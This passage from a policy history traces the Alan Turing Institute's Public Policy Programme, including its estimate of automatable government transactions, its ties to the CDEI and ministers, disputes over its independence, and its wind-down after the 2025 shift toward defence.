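Ministers accepted the Turing as host of the standards hub, but not of regulators' shared capacity, because the hub offered information and training and left government in charge of oversight. Another reason was that the national strategy already included a plan for the hub, so the Turing was delivering government policy by hosting it.

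By 2026 the AI Standards Hub's position was uncertain. Its website still listed Turing staff in August, including Leslie and a research manager who supports the hub's development, but one biography was placeholder Latin text. The website may have described work that had already ended, and the department that funded the hub had closed in July.

### Automating government transactions

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) produced the programme's best-known figure, an estimate that 84% of central government's complex but repetitive transactions with the public were highly automatable. No department commissioned the study. An EPSRC grant and the Turing supported it, GDS supplied data, and staff at the Central Digital and Data Office commented on the work.

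The researchers listed 377 services from 57 central government organisations and estimated that these handled about 965 million transactions a year. One service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounted for more than 600 million. GDS had stopped publishing volumes after 2017, so the researchers used older figures and web searches to find volumes for 118 services. They estimated the rest from the type of service and visits to its web page. The services with known volumes made up 866 million transactions, so most of the total does not depend on these estimates.

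They then set aside services that only provide information, and some others they could not classify or reach. That left 201 services in which an official has to make a decision, with 143 million transactions a year. A researcher read each service's web page, worked out what civil servants would have to do and matched the steps to an international list of 193 work tasks. The most common tasks were filing information and checking that it was accurate. A service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine. The researchers took 0.75 as the threshold for "highly automatable", following earlier work in labour economics.

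By this measure, 149 of the 201 services (74%) passed. The 84% figure is their share of transactions, which is higher because the services that passed were busier on average. PublicTechnology's *More than four in five government transactions ripe for automation* (2024) mistakenly reported that 84% of services could be easily automated. Appeals against visa and immigration decisions ranked as the least suitable, with about 38% of their tasks routine.

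If 84% of the 143 million transactions a year are highly automatable, saving one minute on each of those roughly 120 million transactions would free about 2 million hours. The researchers assumed a working year of 1,693 hours (46.5 weeks of 36.4 hours), so the saving comes to about 1,180 years of work, which they rounded to 1,200. Their abstract applies the one-minute saving to every complex transaction, but that would save about 1,400 years.

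A saving equivalent to the work of 1,200 people is modest relative to the size of the civil service. Straub and colleagues put the civil service at about 500,000 people, of whom 55.7% deliver services, so the saving equals roughly 0.4% of the service-delivery staff. The one-minute figure is also only an illustration, since nobody timed officials before and after automation. A saving of ten minutes would make the total ten times larger.

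The 84% depends on some generous assumptions. The researchers treated routine tasks as automatable and gave every task equal weight, although checking a document may take far longer than filing it. They worked from public web pages without involving the departments that ran the services. Most seriously, they had no measure of how much of the work departments had already automated, and those steps offer no new saving. Other choices made the opportunity look smaller than it may be. They left out local government and the health service, and counted only transactions that start a service, so they included about 444,000 new claims for a disability benefit each year but not the work on nearly 1.4 million existing ones. They also looked at 20 services with fewer routine tasks and judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 of them and high potential in one.

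The study gave officials a sensible way to decide where to look first, but its documented links with government are limited to the data and comments that went into it. The Alan Turing Institute repeats the finding on the programme's impact page but does not mention any decision that followed. Ministers later adopted a much larger target of £45 billion in savings, including £36 billion from simplifying and automating public services. Microsoft's published breakdown of the target does not credit the Turing's estimate. The two figures also measure different things, since the target covers the whole public sector and the study covered only part of central government's work. The shared interest in automation therefore does not show that ministers or departments used the 84% figure.

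## The CDEI, staff links, public funding and independence

The CDEI, inside government, and the programme, outside it, worked on much the same problems, but the record shows few formal ties between them. The Turing advised DCMS on the centre's creation in 2018. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) named eight partners in the centre's current work, including the Ministry of Defence, Police Scotland and the Department for Education, but not the Turing. CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) lists the Turing among several organisations outside government that worked on data governance, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

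The best hint of a working relationship comes from the expert panel that reviewed the Turing in 2023 for EPSRC, its main funder. In the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel urged "continued collaboration" with the CDEI on ethics, policy and responsible innovation, which suggests that staff were already working together, but it gave no example. There is no sign that the CDEI commissioned work from the programme, or of a joint publication like the 2019 guide.

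In September 2021 the CDEI listed Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the Turing, among the technical specialists on its refreshed advisory board, whose members were to help with projects and shape the centre's plans. The announcement did not mention the Turing. Weller's field was AI, not public policy, so Weller's membership links the CDEI to the institute but does not show that the Public Policy Programme had any influence on the centre's work.

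### Where their work overlapped

The two bodies were of similar size. The CDEI grew from three staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, when its annual budget was £4.5 million. When the London School of Economics and Political Science announced its appointment of Cosmina Dorobantu, it said the programme had a full-time research staff of over 55 and more than 100 partners among public bodies in Britain and abroad (LSE, 2025). Both bodies also moved from principles to practice. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, wrote in 2021 that the debate had turned from choosing principles for AI to applying them. The programme's workbooks were also meant to help apply such principles.

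The table lists projects that the CDEI described in 2021 alongside work by the programme, most of it featured on the Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts* page.

| Field | CDEI | The programme |
|---|---|---|
| Children's social care | Guidance for local authorities on data analytics, with the Department for Education | Ethics review of machine learning, published in January 2020 |
| Online platforms | Review of online targeting, which called for regulators to oversee the systems that choose content | Study with Ofcom of Twitter abuse aimed at Premier League footballers |
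| Public attitudes | Polling on data sharing | National survey in which more than 60% supported laws and regulations to guide AI |
| Local government | Frameworks to help councils use data | Digital ethics with Greater Manchester; a data charter with Camden |
| Openness about algorithms | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | *Explaining decisions made with AI*, with the Information Commissioner's Office |

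The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the CDEI was developing by September 2021, is the clearest example of what the centre gained from being part of government. Under both the standard and the 2019 guide, teams write down what a system does and who is responsible for it, but Leslie's process log is mainly for the team and its auditors, while a transparency record is for the public. A team that had kept Leslie's log would have had much of the material for a transparency record, although there is no evidence that the CDEI derived the standard from the log.

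The government made its own standard compulsory for central departments, while the Turing could only recommend its guide. But public bodies had published few records under the standard by early 2025, so the requirement had not achieved much either. Because the CDEI was inside government, ministers could disband its board, rename it and divide up its staff. They could not do this directly to the Turing's programme, because it belonged to a charity.

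### Secondments, advisory seats and Parliament

Few secondments are identified in public records. The EPSRC panel found that the Turing had embedded staff in government departments and called this "very valuable", but did not name the people or the departments. It also heard that the institute could not always work at the pace departments needed, and thought the embedded staff had not solved this.

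Advisory seats are better documented. Helen Margetts sat on the Home Office Scientific Advisory Council from 2019 to 2026, according to LSE (2026). Dorobantu served on the Department for International Trade's Trade and Economy Panel, the Mayor of London's Data Advisory Board and a forum on AI run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Dorobantu also advised the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science on long-term strategy. LSE gives no dates for these roles and mentions no seat at the CDEI or the Office for AI. The programme's two leaders therefore had regular access to government, but mostly to bodies other than the programme's main partners on AI policy.

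Members of the programme also gave evidence to Parliament. Dorobantu appeared before committees as an expert witness, and Florian Ostmann described the AI Standards Hub to a Lords committee. Parliament lists nine posts held by Turing witnesses, five of them in the programme, including two ranks of ethics fellow. The list shows that committees wanted to hear from the programme, but it doesn't record how often its members appeared.

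### The dispute over independence

Some critics thought the Turing was too close to the policies it commented on. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, objected that the 2023 white paper created no new regulator and left people without safeguards when public bodies used AI. His *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023) noted that the Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society had all criticised the white paper's lack of ambition. The Turing was more positive, he wrote, "as could be expected" of a think tank "closely linked to the development of the policy".

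The link was real, since the white paper cited the Turing's 2022 report on regulators. But Sanchez-Graells made the remark in passing and quoted nothing that the institute had toned down. The 2022 report had also recommended support for existing regulators, so its researchers could have welcomed a similar policy without deferring to anyone. The commission for the report may still have narrowed their thinking, because the Office for AI asked them how regulators could cope with AI after the government had already decided to rely on those regulators. The institute's friendly reaction in 2023 doesn't show whether it did.

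Turing researchers did publish criticism of government policy. Huw Roberts and colleagues, including Alexander Babuta and Christopher Thomas of the Turing, assessed the white paper in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023). They thought a sector-led approach could work, but warned that the government's growing wish to promote innovation by weakening checks would undermine it. They also warned that the UK could end up following other jurisdictions instead of leading them.

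Thomas returned to the subject in February 2024, in a blog post with Alex Krook about the government's response to its consultation. They found the new guidance for regulators too general for those who wanted clear direction. They pointed out that regulators outside the "key" group had no deadline for publishing their plans, and they wanted a precautionary approach to present risks rather than monitoring alone. They also welcomed the guidance and the new funding, and advertised the Turing's work as "shaping the white paper approach".

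Sanchez-Graells was therefore right that the institute was close to the policy, but wrong if he meant that its researchers could not criticise the policy. Their objections concerned money, detail and the weakening of checks, and they did not share his view that the whole design was mistaken. One would expect roughly this from experts who want officials to keep listening to them, and it is a milder problem than censorship. The institute's funding was the more serious threat to the programme's independence.

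### How the core grant gave government leverage

The core grant pays for the Turing's executive, rent, and legal, personnel and computing services, as well as some research. The EPSRC panel noted that the institute's other income depended on this money. The core funder can therefore put all the institute's projects at risk, whereas a department that commissions a study can cancel only that study. At the time of the panel's review, the founding universities no longer contributed core funding, but each board member still had a veto.

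The panel supported another five years of funding, at no less than £15 million a year. It said the single-year grants of the previous two years had prevented proper planning. It set four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. One condition required the Turing to say which existing activities it would stop or repurpose. The Turing had to satisfy EPSRC on all four, or at least agree a timetable, before it received more core funding.

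In 2024 the Chancellor announced that EPSRC would pay the institute £100 million. The Turing described this as core funding over five years, an average of £20 million a year, which was a third more than the panel's minimum. It also gave the institute the longer funding period that the panel had wanted.

Public policy was already losing its central place in the institute's plans. The Turing's March 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0, had organised its research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health. Policy was not one of them, but the Public Policy Programme's work fitted two other aims of the strategy. According to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the challenges would come with a programme of activity to ensure "a fair digital society", and the strategy would help to drive an informed public conversation.

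The EPSRC panel called the production of internationally recognised guidance on AI for policy-makers "a significant achievement" and found that some departments trusted the Turing's advice. However, nobody had defined what the institute was supposed to do for government. The panel asked for a clear role, whether giving advice or carrying out commissioned research, and for a register of interests. If ministers wanted the Turing to be a main source of independent advice, they would have to give it a higher-level mandate, a different staffing model and significant extra money. This was a natural time to secure the programme's future, but ministers set a different priority in their next instruction.

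### The technology secretary's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's board proposing that the institute shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability (AI that the country itself controls). Lord Vallance, then a minister of state, confirmed this in an answer to the Lords reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Kyle acknowledged that the Turing was independent but wanted it to deliver value for money, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*. Employees alleged that he had also threatened to withdraw its funding.

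The institute agreed within weeks. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, and its chair, Douglas Gurr, promised on 15 August to "step up" defence and security work, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They said they would continue environmental and health research where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders, but gave no similar assurance about public policy.

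Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, after months of unrest over job cuts and cancelled projects. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* reports that about 50 of the Turing's more than 400 employees had learned they were at risk of redundancy. At a staff meeting after the resignation, Gurr and other leaders allegedly said that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), which does not name its source. If the account is accurate, managers were choosing research subjects by guessing what ministers would fund, and no minister had to order the programme's closure.

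A DSIT spokesperson defended the department's part in the affair, telling Times Higher Education that the institute relied heavily on public money, so "it is fair that we have some kind of input". This argument is reasonable for research that serves a national goal, but much weaker for advice on ethics and regulation, which government may need most when ministers do not want to hear it. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that some defence work would be welcome but said the country needed "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. He had wanted the Turing to be the "powerhouse" for such advice and thought the change would be hard to reverse.

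### What happened to the programme

By early September 2025 both co-directors had left, and a member of the Lords asked the government for its view of the programme's "potential closure". In his reply of 19 September, also on Parallel Parliament, Vallance neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects, and that it was an independent organisation handling the matter internally. A day earlier, in the answer about Kyle's letter, he had said that government was "working closely" with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision. Both statements can be true, but together they let ministers set the institute's direction while leaving it to answer for the cuts.

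The Turing announced its new science programme in October. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025) lists its three areas as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not match its new direction. This figure covers the whole institute and includes completed projects as well as cancelled ones, so it does not measure the damage to policy research.

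The programme had most likely stopped operating as a distinct unit by the end of 2025, although the institute does not appear to have formally announced its closure. The programme's web pages were still online in 2026, but the newest dated item on its impact page was from February 2025, and the institute's main research menu listed defence, environment, health and fundamental research. LSE dates Margetts's directorship from 2018 to 2025 and describes the programme's work in the past tense.

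Much of the programme's leadership moved to LSE's Data Science Institute. Dorobantu joined as a professor in practice in September 2025, when Margetts was already a senior adviser there. In March 2026 Ostmann, who had led the AI Standards Hub, and Thomas, who had led a project on regulators' readiness for AI, joined as policy fellows to expand the institute's work on AI governance and train policy-makers, according to LSE (2026). In June LSE appointed Margetts as director of the Data Science Institute and Dorobantu as co-director. The four took with them much of the Turing's experience with regulators and standards, so officials who want advice on these subjects may now have to ask a university.

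Leslie seems to have stayed at the Turing. Queen Mary University of London's undated profile, *Professor David Leslie*, still lists him as the institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research. The programme's publications have also survived. GDS was still linking to the 2019 guide in December 2025, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, had adopted a Turing framework for assessing the human rights risks of AI a year earlier. Public bodies can keep using these texts without the programme, but the texts need updating, and it is unclear who at the Turing now has the staff to do it.

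### The reviews of 2026

Kyle lost the technology brief in September 2025, but the policy continued. In April 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* published the conclusions of an independent midterm review. The panel found scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, whereas in 2024 the funder had backed three challenges as well as a fair digital society. The recommendation was much the same as the narrower focus a minister had requested nine months earlier. The panel may have reached this view on the merits, since the earlier review had also found the institute's strategy unclear, but its advice left little room for general work on how government should use AI.

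The panel's other recommendations included restoring external scientific advice and scrutiny at the Turing and setting its priorities more openly. These two changes could protect whatever policy work remains. Outside advisers could at least object if the institute dropped a subject because ministers had lost interest in it. The panel also wanted stakeholders on the board and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. These changes could tie the institute more closely to its funder, depending on who gets the seats and how EPSRC defines value.

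UKRI gave the Turing and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November Times Higher Education reported a finding of "positive progress" on value for money for the taxpayer. That should make the core grant safer. But the institute is now working towards a mission centred on security, and progress on that mission does not suggest that the Turing will rebuild its public policy research.
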